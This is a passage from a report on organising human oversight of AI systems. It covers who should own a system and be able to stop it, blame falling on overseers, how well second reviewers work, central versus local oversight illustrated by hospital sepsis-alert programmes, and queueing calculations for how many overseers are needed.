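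There is little direct evidence on how much naming an owner helps. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) tested AI agents, not people. Single agents scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than ordinary teams of agents, but teams with a designated safety lead closed that gap, scoring 26 points higher than ordinary teams. A written safety document alone helped only modestly. Most of the gap came from differences in how often the agents tested for harm, discovered it and fixed it. The size of the effect may not carry over to employees, who have workloads, careers and managers to think about.

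### Whether the owner can act

Gaube and colleagues set two preconditions for a successful intervention, capability and feasibility. To be capable, the overseer needs permission, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, willingness to act, and coordination with anyone who shares the work. Feasibility depends on whether the intervention is available, whether it would address the risk, and what time, effort, money or new dangers it would involve.

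The technician in the hiring example may be fully able to stop the module but hesitate because of the work this would create for others. If 900 applicants are waiting and each recording takes 20 minutes to watch, stopping the module would leave 300 hours of work for hiring managers who are expected to fill vacancies quickly. The company can make stopping more feasible by deciding in advance to extend the deadline, bring in extra reviewers or interview everyone who meets the basic requirements.

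The hiring manager, by contrast, can easily ignore a score, but will have no reason to do so without noticing that the transcript is wrong. Willingness also matters, and employers can easily overlook it because it does not appear in a job description. A manager whose boss praises fast hiring may accept a doubtful score despite having the skill and permission to reject it.

Sometimes a complete stop is impossible. Aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait while an engineer repairs the air traffic control software, so many air traffic organisations keep basic backup systems that do just enough to land every aircraft safely. Any deployer whose staff depend on an AI system from minute to minute needs a comparable fallback, and should document it alongside the owner's power to stop the system.

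If an owner cannot act in time, the deployer could set an earlier trigger, give the power to someone who is present, or restrict what the system may do. If none of these works, the deployer should not count human oversight as protection against that risk.

### Responsibility without authority

An overseer who could not have prevented an accident may still get the blame for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises Elish's argument that the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, while the system itself receives little scrutiny.

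One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors during a storm and the flight computers switched to a mode that required manual flying. The pilots could not make sense of the situation. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), they were blamed as the primary cause because the autopilot had done nothing that counted as a malfunction under its certification process. The paper predicts that if a hospital chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine, blame will likewise fall on the nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot.

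*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why blame falls on the person nearest to an accident. Their failure to intervene is the most visible cause, and they are often the easiest to sue. The paper also recommends examining whether the job's demands on that person were too high. A deployer should do this when assigning the task, because after an accident it is too late to give the overseer more time or authority.

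*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses an extreme case, a control-room fault where the automated alerts are much more reliable than the operator's own judgement. Given the costs of each kind of mistake, a rational operator should always follow the alerts. The operator then contributes nothing of their own to the outcome, but the law may still hold them fully responsible. An operator with information that the alert system lacks could contribute something, so a deployer should be able to say what its overseers know or notice beyond what the system detects.

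People do not always blame the nearest human most. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated. In another study, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. But people assigned some responsibility even to occupants of fully automated vehicles who had no direct control, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm.

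Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue that organisations reduce risk by giving control and accountability to the same people. By control they mean understanding what a system is doing, predicting what it will do and being able to influence it. Accountability means having to justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Someone who is accountable but lacks control wants to prevent harm but cannot, while someone who has control without being accountable may put their own interests first. The two problems often occur together, for example when a manager sets an impossible pace for reviews and then blames the reviewer for each missed error.

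Grote and colleagues argue that who should be accountable depends on how far the system acts and adapts on its own. If users can understand and correct it, they can answer for the results, and developers must answer for giving them the means to do so. If users cannot, accountability should shift to the developers, who can freeze the model or limit the conditions in which it operates. Senior managers who push developers to build systems that the developers cannot control should answer for the results.

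Grote and colleagues do not test this theory, but earlier research they cite supports parts of it. For example, accountability causes less stress in people who have more control over their work. In the hiring example, the theory sensibly implies that if hiring managers have no time to watch the recordings, whoever set their workload should answer for the wrong rejections.

AESIA's advice on automation bias fits poorly with this rule. AESIA recommends making people aware that final responsibility for a prediction or decision lies with those who interact with the system, who must be properly trained. Trained staff may still lack enough time or a stop button, so an employer should check that they have both before telling them that they are responsible.

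### Whether two reviewers are safer than one

Adding a second reviewer can strengthen a weak check, but not if the two rely too much on each other. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses 20%. If a second, equally good reviewer works independently, together they miss 20% of that 20%, or 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 55%, together they miss 45% of 45%, or about 20%, which is no better than one reviewer working alone.

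Two careful reviewers can also miss the same errors. Suppose that 10 of every 100 errors are invisible to anyone reading the transcript, and that each reviewer independently catches 80 of the other 90. Together they miss about 11, including all 10 of the invisible ones.

| Reviewers | Errors each one catches | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% |
| Two, working independently | 80% | 4% |
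| Two who relax | 55% | 20% |
| Two with a shared blind spot | 80% | 11% |

Individual feedback may make relaxed reviewers more careful, but it will not remove a blind spot that reviewers share. Removing a shared blind spot requires giving one reviewer different information, such as the recording instead of the transcript.

Experiments on pairs have had mixed results. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) examined whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 144 students used a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

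On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. However, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. The results therefore apply better to a second reviewer who is busy with other work than to one with nothing else to do.

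Skitka also found that students who learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reduce errors significantly, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. This fits research cited by Grote and colleagues, which found that accountability reduces biased decisions only if people understand the bias. None of the training reduced the number of missed events.

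Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how hard each person was checking, which Skitka did not do. Their 36 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, handling two other tasks while checking 144 automated decisions. Those working alone fully checked 112 on average, compared with 85 for those who believed that a partner was checking the same decisions. Psychologists call this social loafing, where people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone.

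Together, the pairs checked 125 decisions, compared with 112 for people working alone, but in such a small experiment the difference could be due to chance. Two people as careful as those working alone would have covered about 137 if they had checked independently, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the expected gain.

In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored automation alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only their team's performance to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. But when partners expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. An employer with two reviewers should therefore record what each one finds and tell them it will.

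Newer experiments are more favourable to second reviewers. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, participants searched blurred images for the letter E among similar letters, a task modelled on mammography. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent people of the same ability. Cymek found no sign of social loafing. Pairs also raised more false alarms (an average of 3.0 over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone) because a mark from either inspector counted.

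In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks and spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

The different tasks may explain why the earlier pairs did worse. In the chemical plant, both partners monitored the same process at the same time, and skipping a check gave them more time for other work. Cymek's later participants had only one task and believed they were inspecting the images in turn. These were short laboratory studies, and the evidence from real mammography is no clearer. Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found that a second reader slightly increased the number of cancers detected, while others found no increase or one outweighed by false alarms.

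Adding reviewers can eventually reduce the share of errors caught. Suppose a lone reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each extra colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three reviewers would catch about 88% between them, four would catch 82%, and five would catch only 67%. Cymek and colleagues cite a similar calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which teams of two or three do better than one person but larger teams eventually do worse.

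### Two people and a face match

The AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two trained employees would each have to compare the faces before anyone turned the visitor away.

Under the Act both reviewers must agree, whereas in Cymek's experiments either inspector could mark a target. Requiring agreement reduces false matches but also loses some true ones. If each reviewer independently accepts 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, both will accept only 4% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. That loss is acceptable when a false match could lead staff to stop an innocent person. For brain scans, letting either reviewer flag a bleed would usually be safer, because missing one may be the greater danger.

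The Act does not explain what "separately" means in practice. AESIA recommends a procedure for the two checks but does not set out its steps. In Cymek's study, second inspectors searched for less time when they could see earlier marks, so each reviewer should record an answer before seeing the other's. Both will still know that the system has proposed a match, so automation bias may affect both. The deployer can check for this by including some known false matches, as the section on testing describes.

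If the reviewers disagree, the deployer is not allowed to act on the match. The stadium should name the person who tells the staff at the gate and set a short time limit, because the visitor may be waiting there. Lawmakers can exempt areas such as policing and border control from the rule, but a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so an exempt authority would have good reason to keep the second check voluntarily.

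## Choosing a central team, local overseers or a mixture

An overseer with a clear task, a deputy and a stop button may still be in the wrong place to notice a problem. Someone at head office may never meet the patient or applicant whom an AI system is scoring. If the overseer works on site, they may never learn that ten other sites have the same fault. Direct comparisons of the two arrangements are scarce. The most useful cases come from hospitals that use software to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that can shut down the organs. Doctors can treat sepsis if they catch it early, but its early signs look like those of many other illnesses.

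### Three models in one hospital group

Suppose a group of ten hospitals uses a model that scores each emergency patient's risk of sepsis. The table shows three ways to organise oversight of the model.

| | Who sees what | Who can stop what | How a warning travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central team** | Nurses at head office see every patient's score and records, but no patients | The team can dismiss any alert and switch the model off at all ten hospitals | By telephone, from head office to the doctor treating the patient |
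| **Local overseers** | Nurses in each department see alerts for their own patients, whom they can also examine | A nurse can dismiss an alert, and the head of department can switch the model off there | In person, from nurse to doctor; a suspicion that the model is failing goes to the head of department and may get no further |
| **Mixed model** | Bedside nurses see their own alerts; a central team sees all alerts and how staff responded | Nurses can dismiss alerts, departments can switch the model off locally, and the central team can switch it off everywhere | Bedside staff handle alerts, and the central team calls if nobody responds; reports of faults go to the central team, which warns the other hospitals |

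Some American hospital groups already use central or mixed oversight. At UCHealth, which has 14 hospitals, a Virtual Health Center raises the alarm when software detects early signs of sepsis. The group says it prevents about 1,000 more sepsis deaths a year than hospitals with average mortality would (*How UCHealth uses its EHR to reduce sepsis deaths*, Becker's Hospital Review). Novant Health uses a mixed model, in which an alert prompts bedside staff, and intensive-care doctors and nurses working remotely then check that the patient gets the recommended treatment. A Novant doctor says completion of that treatment improved by 30% within three months of the remote checks starting in 2020 (*How Novant cut sepsis mortality in half*, Becker's Hospital Review). Both figures come from the groups themselves, and neither separates the effect of where the overseers work from the effects of other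 changes at the hospitals.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. Earlier warning software at Duke had caused alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms that go off too often, and had not improved patients' outcomes. The designers concluded that frontline staff might be the wrong people to receive alerts, so they chose the hospital's rapid response nurses, who already helped with deteriorating patients on other wards.

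One of these nurses carried a tablet showing every patient in the emergency department and handed it over at the end of each 12-hour shift. The model updated each patient's risk every hour, and separate software checked every five minutes for patients who already met the sepsis criteria. When a patient met the criteria or was at high risk, the nurse read the medical record and telephoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat the patient, keep watching or dismiss the alert. If the physician chose treatment, the nurse tracked the tests and drugs due within three and six hours and followed up on anything missing. Duke centralised the monitoring but left every treatment decision with the emergency physicians.

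The designers set the alert threshold partly to suit the nurse's workload, agreeing on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. In a three-month trial run before launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 were at high risk. A threshold set to suit one nurse may exclude patients a larger team would have had time to check, so a hospital that copies this method should count the septic patients who fall below the threshold.

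A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders oversaw the whole programme. It received weekly figures on alerts and treatment, and it approved changes to the app and to how staff used it.

### The work nobody had planned

The design required nurses to phone senior doctors, often strangers, and raise a diagnosis the doctors had not made. One nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*. They call the nurses' efforts to make the new arrangement work "repair work" and argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue it.

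Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses had taught themselves to group several patients into one call, avoid shift changes and ask whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned a detail from the patient's record to show they had read it.

This tact could cause delays. Grouping calls spared the physicians some interruptions, but the first patient in the group had to wait for the others. Nurses sometimes held off calling about a high-risk patient until more test results arrived, which used up part of the head start the prediction was supposed to give. One nurse described waiting an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy resuscitating someone.

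The physicians found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new from them. One complained that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, even though the order showed that the physician was already considering infection. But physicians said they were more likely to ignore a computer alert than a person. Duke later stopped requiring calls when a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

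Duke also changed whom the nurses called about unfinished treatment. At first they called a charge nurse, who managed arrivals and was expected to pass the message on. The committee later let them call the bedside nurse directly, which removed a step where the message could get lost.

The rapid response nurses had little power to press a warning. One told Sandhu and colleagues that if physicians were not worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them", because the physicians knew the patients. Deferring is reasonable when the physician has examined the patient and the nurse has not, but a mistaken dismissal may then go unchallenged. A hospital using this design should therefore let the nurse ask a second physician for an opinion.

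### What the results show

Duke reported that staff gave the full recommended treatment much more often. In Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, a Duke manager put the average at 28% from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018 and 63% in the next two quarters. *Sepsis Watch*, by Duke's innovation institute (DIHI), also reports that the rate doubled.

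These figures may overstate the improvement. Sendak and colleagues found that in the six months from March 2018, before the launch, 50.9% of patients with sepsis received the antibiotics and both tests due within three hours. The two starting figures probably use different definitions of sepsis or of complete treatment. If 50.9% is the fairer starting figure, the gain was about 12 percentage points instead of 35.

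It is less clear whether fewer patients died. Hao reports that managers and clinicians believed deaths had fallen dramatically. The clinical trial ended in July 2019 with 32,003 participants, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. More than four years later, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, knew of no published patient outcomes. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model at another health system, Summa Health. Such a study can show whether the predictions work elsewhere, but not whether a central nurse working by telephone improves care.

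Elish and Watkins raised another possibility, summarised by Royer (2020) in *Repairing Innovation*, that the calls may have helped by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds, whether or not the model chose the right patients. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same calls about patients picked by a simple checklist. Until someone does, Sepsis Watch is only weak evidence that a central team saves lives, although it is good evidence that such a team can do the work.

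### Alerts at the bedside in San Diego

Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health sent their alerts straight to the nurse looking after the patient. Boussina and colleagues explain that nurses open patients' records often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and miss an alert that appears only in an open record. Nurses chose a response to each alert, such as telling the doctor immediately or stating that no infection was suspected. They chose to tell the doctor immediately in more than half of cases and closed only about 6% of alerts without responding.

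Over the first five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues expected from earlier trends. Staff completed the recommended treatment in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%. The study had no comparison group from the same period, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. San Diego still has better published evidence on patients' survival than Duke, but they used different models and measures, so the results cannot show which location is better.

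San Diego's nurses may have avoided alarm fatigue because they saw few alerts: 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse. The system's model, COMPOSER, also labels unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of raising an alarm, which cut false alarms by 75% in earlier work. At Duke, by contrast, about 21 patients a day would have meant roughly ten per shift for the nurse with the tablet. Duke's earlier alerts may have failed because there were too many, in which case better alerts might have worked at the bedside too.

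However, a nurse who sees fewer than two alerts a month has little chance to learn which kinds of patient the model tends to get wrong, whereas Duke's nurses could see two in a morning.

### What changes when the overseer moves

Local overseers know things that never reach the records. A bedside nurse, for example, can see that a patient has become confused. This knowledge matters less when the records contain everything needed to spot an error, as they might for a duplicate invoice. A central overseer can even be better informed when the task depends on recognising how the model tends to behave, because practice with hundreds of alerts may help more than seeing the patient.

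Speed depends on how many people must pass on the warning and whether the last of them is free to act. A central team adds at least one handover, which at Duke could use up much of a three-hour treatment window. On a ward where everyone is busy, though, an alert may go unread until a remote nurse calls. Physician's Weekly reports on TREWS, a sepsis alert system at five hospitals. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients studied. Fast responses may have helped, but clinicians may also have confirmed the more obvious and treatable cases first.

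A central team can be consistent more easily because it can apply one rule to everybody, but this becomes a weakness when the sites differ. Boussina and colleagues note that University of Michigan researchers found a widely used sepsis model substantially less accurate at their hospital than its vendor had reported. If a hospital group set one threshold for all its sites from the vendor's figures, it would treat some patients badly because the model is less accurate at their hospital.

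A central team can also find patterns that overseers at a single site can't see. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the researcher Johann Laux imagines a recruitment tool with a fairness rule that each sex's rate of invitation to interview must be at least 80% of the other's. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the tool suggests inviting four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the rule, but a recruiter might reasonably think that four and three are close enough.

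Laux uses the example to show that overseers still have to make value judgements after someone has set a number. But suppose the same result occurs in 50 vacancies. The employer has now invited 200 of 500 men and only 150 of 500 women, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Each recruiter made a defensible decision, and the problem is visible only to someone who looks at all 50 vacancies. A central team can do this, but it loses the advantage if every site records its results differently.

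Centralisation also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose anyone who sets an alert threshold has a 10% chance of getting it badly wrong. If one team sets it for ten hospitals, there is a 10% chance that all ten have a bad threshold. If each hospital sets its own independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets it wrong, but almost no chance that all do. Either way, the average is one bad threshold per ten hospitals. Local choices limit the damage from a single mistake, and a hospital with odd results can be compared with the others. A central mistake is harder to notice but quicker to correct, because one change fixes every site. Local choice doesn't limit the damage if all ten hospitals copy the vendor's default.

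Independence is another common reason to centralise, since a department may be reluctant to report problems with a system that it chose and relies on to meet its targets. A central team is no more independent if it built the system or is responsible for its success. At Duke, the committee that monitored Sepsis Watch's effectiveness was also meant to promote its use. That made sense for a new tool that staff might otherwise ignore, but someone else should have the job of asking whether to switch it off.

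Finally, a central team can spread its fixed costs over many sites and may need fewer people on duty, as calculated in the next section. Duke put about 8,000 staff hours into Sepsis Watch, not counting students and trainees, and later extended it to the emergency departments of its two other hospitals. Those hospitals still needed their own workflows, which reduced the saving. A central team's budget also leaves out the time physicians lose to its calls. If a remote reviewer needs ten minutes to read a record that the bedside nurse already knows, centralising the review may cost more overall.

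### Can institutions make up for fallible overseers?

Moving overseers will not help if people cannot do the job from any location. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people generally cannot perform the checks that such policies expect of them, and that a nominal reviewer can make a bad algorithm look safe. He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. A public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

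The experiments on automation bias described earlier support Green's doubts about individual reviewers. But someone still has to monitor a system after a committee approves it. No committee could have foreseen the changed image description that stopped Mayo Clinic's brain-imaging algorithm from running. Green's proposal works best as a first step, because it lets an institution reject a system before asking anyone to oversee it.

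In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Laux answers a similar worry with an idea from democratic theory. Democracies limit officials' powers, require them to give reasons and let other people challenge their decisions, so that government doesn't depend on every official being competent and honest. Laux would likewise design human oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. This is a reason to have a central team check local overseers, but equally a reason not to make that team the final judge of its own performance.

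Other researchers doubt that oversight has a single centre. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) apply the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied the rules people actually follow in institutions, including unwritten ones. They point out that in British hospitals, clinical teams, professional regulators, medical colleges and the courts all oversee doctors' decisions. Some checks are unwritten, as when a senior doctor asks a junior to give reasons for a recommendation. If the junior is relying on an AI score that neither of them can explain, the senior doctor may no longer be able to spot a weak argument by asking.

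Morgan and colleagues base their analysis mainly on existing literature and call for more empirical research. Having many overseers also brings back diffusion of responsibility, and junior staff may hesitate to question a consultant. Many centres are therefore useful only if each has a definite task.

An organisation may also choose where to place its overseers for reasons unrelated to safety. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that rules requiring human oversight give managers a way to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. If a company proposes to make its most junior staff the final reviewers, it helps to ask whether it chose them because they have the best information or because they are the easiest to blame.

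### The case for local discretion

The best argument for local discretion is that the people who write central rules can't foresee every situation, and staff on site are the first to meet the ones they missed. At Duke, nurses worked out how to make the calls acceptable, and feedback from staff led the committee to send messages directly to bedside nurses. Elish told Hao that developing the tool specifically for Duke's emergency department was key to its success.

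Discretion also keeps people in practice. A caseworker who only confirms scores will gradually lose the ability to judge a claim without them, and so will oversee poorly when the scores are wrong. Morgan and colleagues raise the same concern about medical training, since doctors who never learned to do a task may be unable to supervise a system that does it. Discretion also lets the people affected explain unusual circumstances to someone with the power to take them into account.

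The main objection is that overseers can use their discretion in prejudiced ways. In the podcast, Laux notes that people sometimes rely on technology only when it agrees with what they already believe. A recruiter who overrides low scores only for applicants from a favourite university is using local discretion without drawing on local knowledge.

Local overseers should be free to depart from the system's output in individual cases, provided they record why. A central team should compare these decisions across sites to look for patterns, but leave individual decisions alone unless they are clearly dangerous or unlawful. If the team reverses every unusual decision, local overseers will soon stop making them.

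### A procedure for placing each layer

A deployer can work through these steps separately for each AI system.

1. **Decide whether to use the system.** Someone outside the unit that wants it should ask for evidence that people can catch its serious errors. If they cannot, the deployer should restrict the system or reject it.
2. **Place real-time oversight.** Estimate the time between an output and any harm, and list what an overseer needs to know to spot a mistake. Choose local overseers if they need to see the person or place, or if a call would take too long. Choose a central team if the records are enough and local staff cannot respond reliably. If local staff have the right knowledge but may miss alerts, let them decide and have a central team follow up.
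3. **Place systemic oversight.** Use a central team when several sites have the same system, and have a local contact explain unusual figures. With only one site, choose someone outside the unit's management.
4. **Place compliance oversight.** Choose someone who did not build or buy the system and does not benefit from its use.
5. **Assign the power to stop.** Give it to whoever is likely to see the danger first, even if that person belongs to a different layer. Give someone else the decision to restart.
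6. **Follow a practice warning.** Start with the person who would notice a fault and contact each person in the chain. If the warning takes longer to arrive than the time estimated in step 2, remove a handover or move the overseer.

### Five systems in one city

Suppose a city government uses five AI systems. Cameras at its six swimming pools detect swimmers in trouble. Software in the emergency control room checks calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A third system flags suspicious benefit claims at 12 offices, a fourth sorts job applications for every department, and a chatbot answers residents' questions about local taxes and rubbish collection. The city could place the overseers as follows.

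| System | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool cameras | Lifeguards at each pool | Central safety team | City audit office |
| Emergency calls | Call handlers in the control room | Doctor outside the control room's management | City audit office |
| Benefit claims | Caseworker, then a second caseworker at another office before payments stop | Central benefits analysts | City audit office |
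| Job applications | Hiring manager for each vacancy | Central equality team | Outside auditor |
| Chatbot | Nobody reads each answer before it goes out | Central team, with tax and waste staff | City audit office |

The pools need local overseers because a lifeguard has to reach a swimmer within seconds. But lifeguards at one pool may get used to 40 false alarms a day without knowing that the other pools have five. The central safety team can spot the difference and send someone to check whether sunlight on the water is causing them. A lifeguard may switch the cameras off immediately, as long as the pool then follows its staffing plan for working without cameras.

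In the control room, central and local oversight are the same, because all the call handlers sit together. The reviewer's independence from managers matters more. Managers who have a target for short calls may not want to hear that the software makes handlers ask too few questions, so a doctor who does not report to them reviews a sample of recordings.

A benefits caseworker may know that a claimant's income varies because of seasonal work, but the caseworker's office may also have a target for detecting fraud. A colleague elsewhere therefore reviews each case before the city stops payments. This second review adds a day, and payments continue in the meantime. For job applications, the city uses an outside auditor because its own audit office uses the same tool to recruit.

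The chatbot gives 3,000 answers a day. Checking each for one minute would take 50 hours, so the city does not rely on people to catch wrong answers before residents read them. It limits the chatbot to approved topics and sends questions about individual tax bills to staff. The central team reads a sample of answers each day and follows up complaints.

To test the arrangement, the city imagines that the chatbot starts giving the wrong deadline for a tax discount on a Friday afternoon. Three callers tell a clerk in the tax office about it. The clerk cannot see the chatbot's other conversations but can switch off its tax answers, and does so at once. The central team then searches the logs, finds 212 residents who received the wrong date and contacts those who left an address. On Monday the head of the tax office checks the corrected answers and decides whether to turn them back on.

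## Calculating how many overseers are needed

A central team can often handle the same work with fewer people than separate local teams. The difference depends on how often cases reach the overseers and how long each one takes. Multiplying the two gives the workload. If an organisation's AI systems send overseers 60 cases an hour and each takes four minutes, this creates 240 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep four people constantly busy. In queueing theory, this is a load of four.

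A ratio of overseers to systems can't replace this calculation. Readers can infer little about the workload of Waymo's remote agents from the ratio of agents to vehicles (covered in a later section) without knowing how often a vehicle needs help and for how long.

### The chance that a case must wait

Four people could not keep up with a load of four. Cases arrive irregularly, and nobody can save a quiet ten minutes for the next rush, so the queue would keep growing. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, gives the chance that a new case finds every overseer busy. For a load *a* and *N* overseers on duty, where *N* is larger than *a*:

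$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{B}{F + B}, \qquad B = \frac{a^N}{N!} \times \frac{N}{N-a}, \qquad F = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{a^k}{k!}$$

*B* is the total weight of the situations in which every overseer is busy, and *F* is the total weight of those in which at least one is free. With eight overseers and a load of four, *B* is about 3.25 and *F* about 51.81, so the chance of waiting, *B* / (*B* + *F*), is 3.25 / 55.06, or 5.9%.

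| Overseers on duty | Time each spends on cases | Cases that must wait | Average wait for those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 2 minutes |
| 7 | 57% | 13.5% | 80 seconds |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 1 minute |

Waiting times rise steeply as overseers approach full capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), which applies the formula to doctors confirming an AI system's output, finds the same sharp rise in larger teams. A team that is nearly always busy can therefore fall badly behind if each case takes slightly longer than planned.

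The formula holds if cases arrive at random around a steady average, many cases are quick to handle and a few take much longer, no case leaves the queue before an overseer takes it, and any free overseer can take any case.

Some cases have a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents, applies Erlang C to actions that need a person's approval. Besanson argues that escalation fails if the average wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action without added cost. In one example, a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more go to a manager, and the system refuses any order that nobody has ruled on within 600 seconds.

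Even if the average wait is within the limit, too many cases may miss it. With five overseers in the table above, the average wait over all cases is 2.2 minutes, but about 12% of cases would still be waiting after six minutes, too late for a four-minute review to finish within ten. A sixth overseer would cut this to 1.4%. Refusing late cases is safe only where doing nothing is safe. A purchase order can wait until tomorrow, but an unanswered sepsis warning should go to another clinician.

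### One pool or four desks

Suppose the 60 cases come equally from four sites. If each site has its own desk, each desk receives 15 cases an hour, a load of one. Two people per desk would leave a third of cases waiting. Three per desk would cut this to 9%, but would take 12 people in all, compared with eight in a single pool. The pool needs fewer people because all its members can help when any site has a rush of cases.

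The saving shrinks if central staff take longer over each case because they lack local knowledge.

| Arrangement | Minutes per case | People on duty | Cases that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four local desks | 4 | 12 | 9% |
| One pool | 4 | 8 | 6% |
| One pool | 6 | 10 | 10.1% |
| One pool | 6 | 11 | 5% |
| One pool | 7 | 12 | 6% |

If a case takes the central team six minutes, the pool needs 11 people to keep the chance of waiting under 10%, and the saving falls from four people to one. A pool of ten only just misses that target, so an employer that treats 10% as a rough guide could use ten and save two. If a case takes seven minutes, there is no saving. An employer should therefore time central staff on a few dozen real cases from each site before centralising.

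These figures are for people on duty, and more must be employed to fill the shifts. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week. If each employee is available for 32 hours a week after leave and training, eight posts require 42 employees and 12 posts require 63. Pooling can save a larger share of staff at night. Four separate desks that each receive one case an hour need four people, but a pool of two could handle all the cases with about a 3% chance that a case has to wait.

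Pooling can also change how people work, which Erlang C leaves out. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* studied a hospital emergency department from 2007 to 2010 and found that giving doctors their own queues of patients, instead of a shared one, was associated with 17% shorter stays and 9% shorter waits. Interviews and observation suggested that doctors with their own queues felt more responsible for their patients and managed the flow of patients through the beds more actively. The study covered medical care rather than AI oversight, and the effect is more likely to apply to overseers who follow a case for hours than to those who make a single four-minute decision.

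### When many systems fail at once

It is reasonable to assume that cases arrive at random when they are unrelated, but one faulty update can make every site's system fail in the same minute. Suppose it adds 60 cases to the usual flow. The pool of eight can finish two cases a minute and normally receives one, so it would need an hour to clear the backlog. Four desks of three have more spare capacity together and would need only half an hour if the extra cases were spread evenly. If all 60 went to one desk, that desk would need two hours.

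Pooling therefore protects well against trouble at one site, but it leaves fewer staff to help when every site has trouble at once. An employer worried about shared faults could keep some of the staff saved by pooling on call. The employer should also give the team the power to stop the system, since clearing 60 bad outputs one by one makes little sense while the system is still producing more.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds this limit, the organisation must slow the AI agents down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This is better than letting the queue grow, which would push reviewers to hurry.

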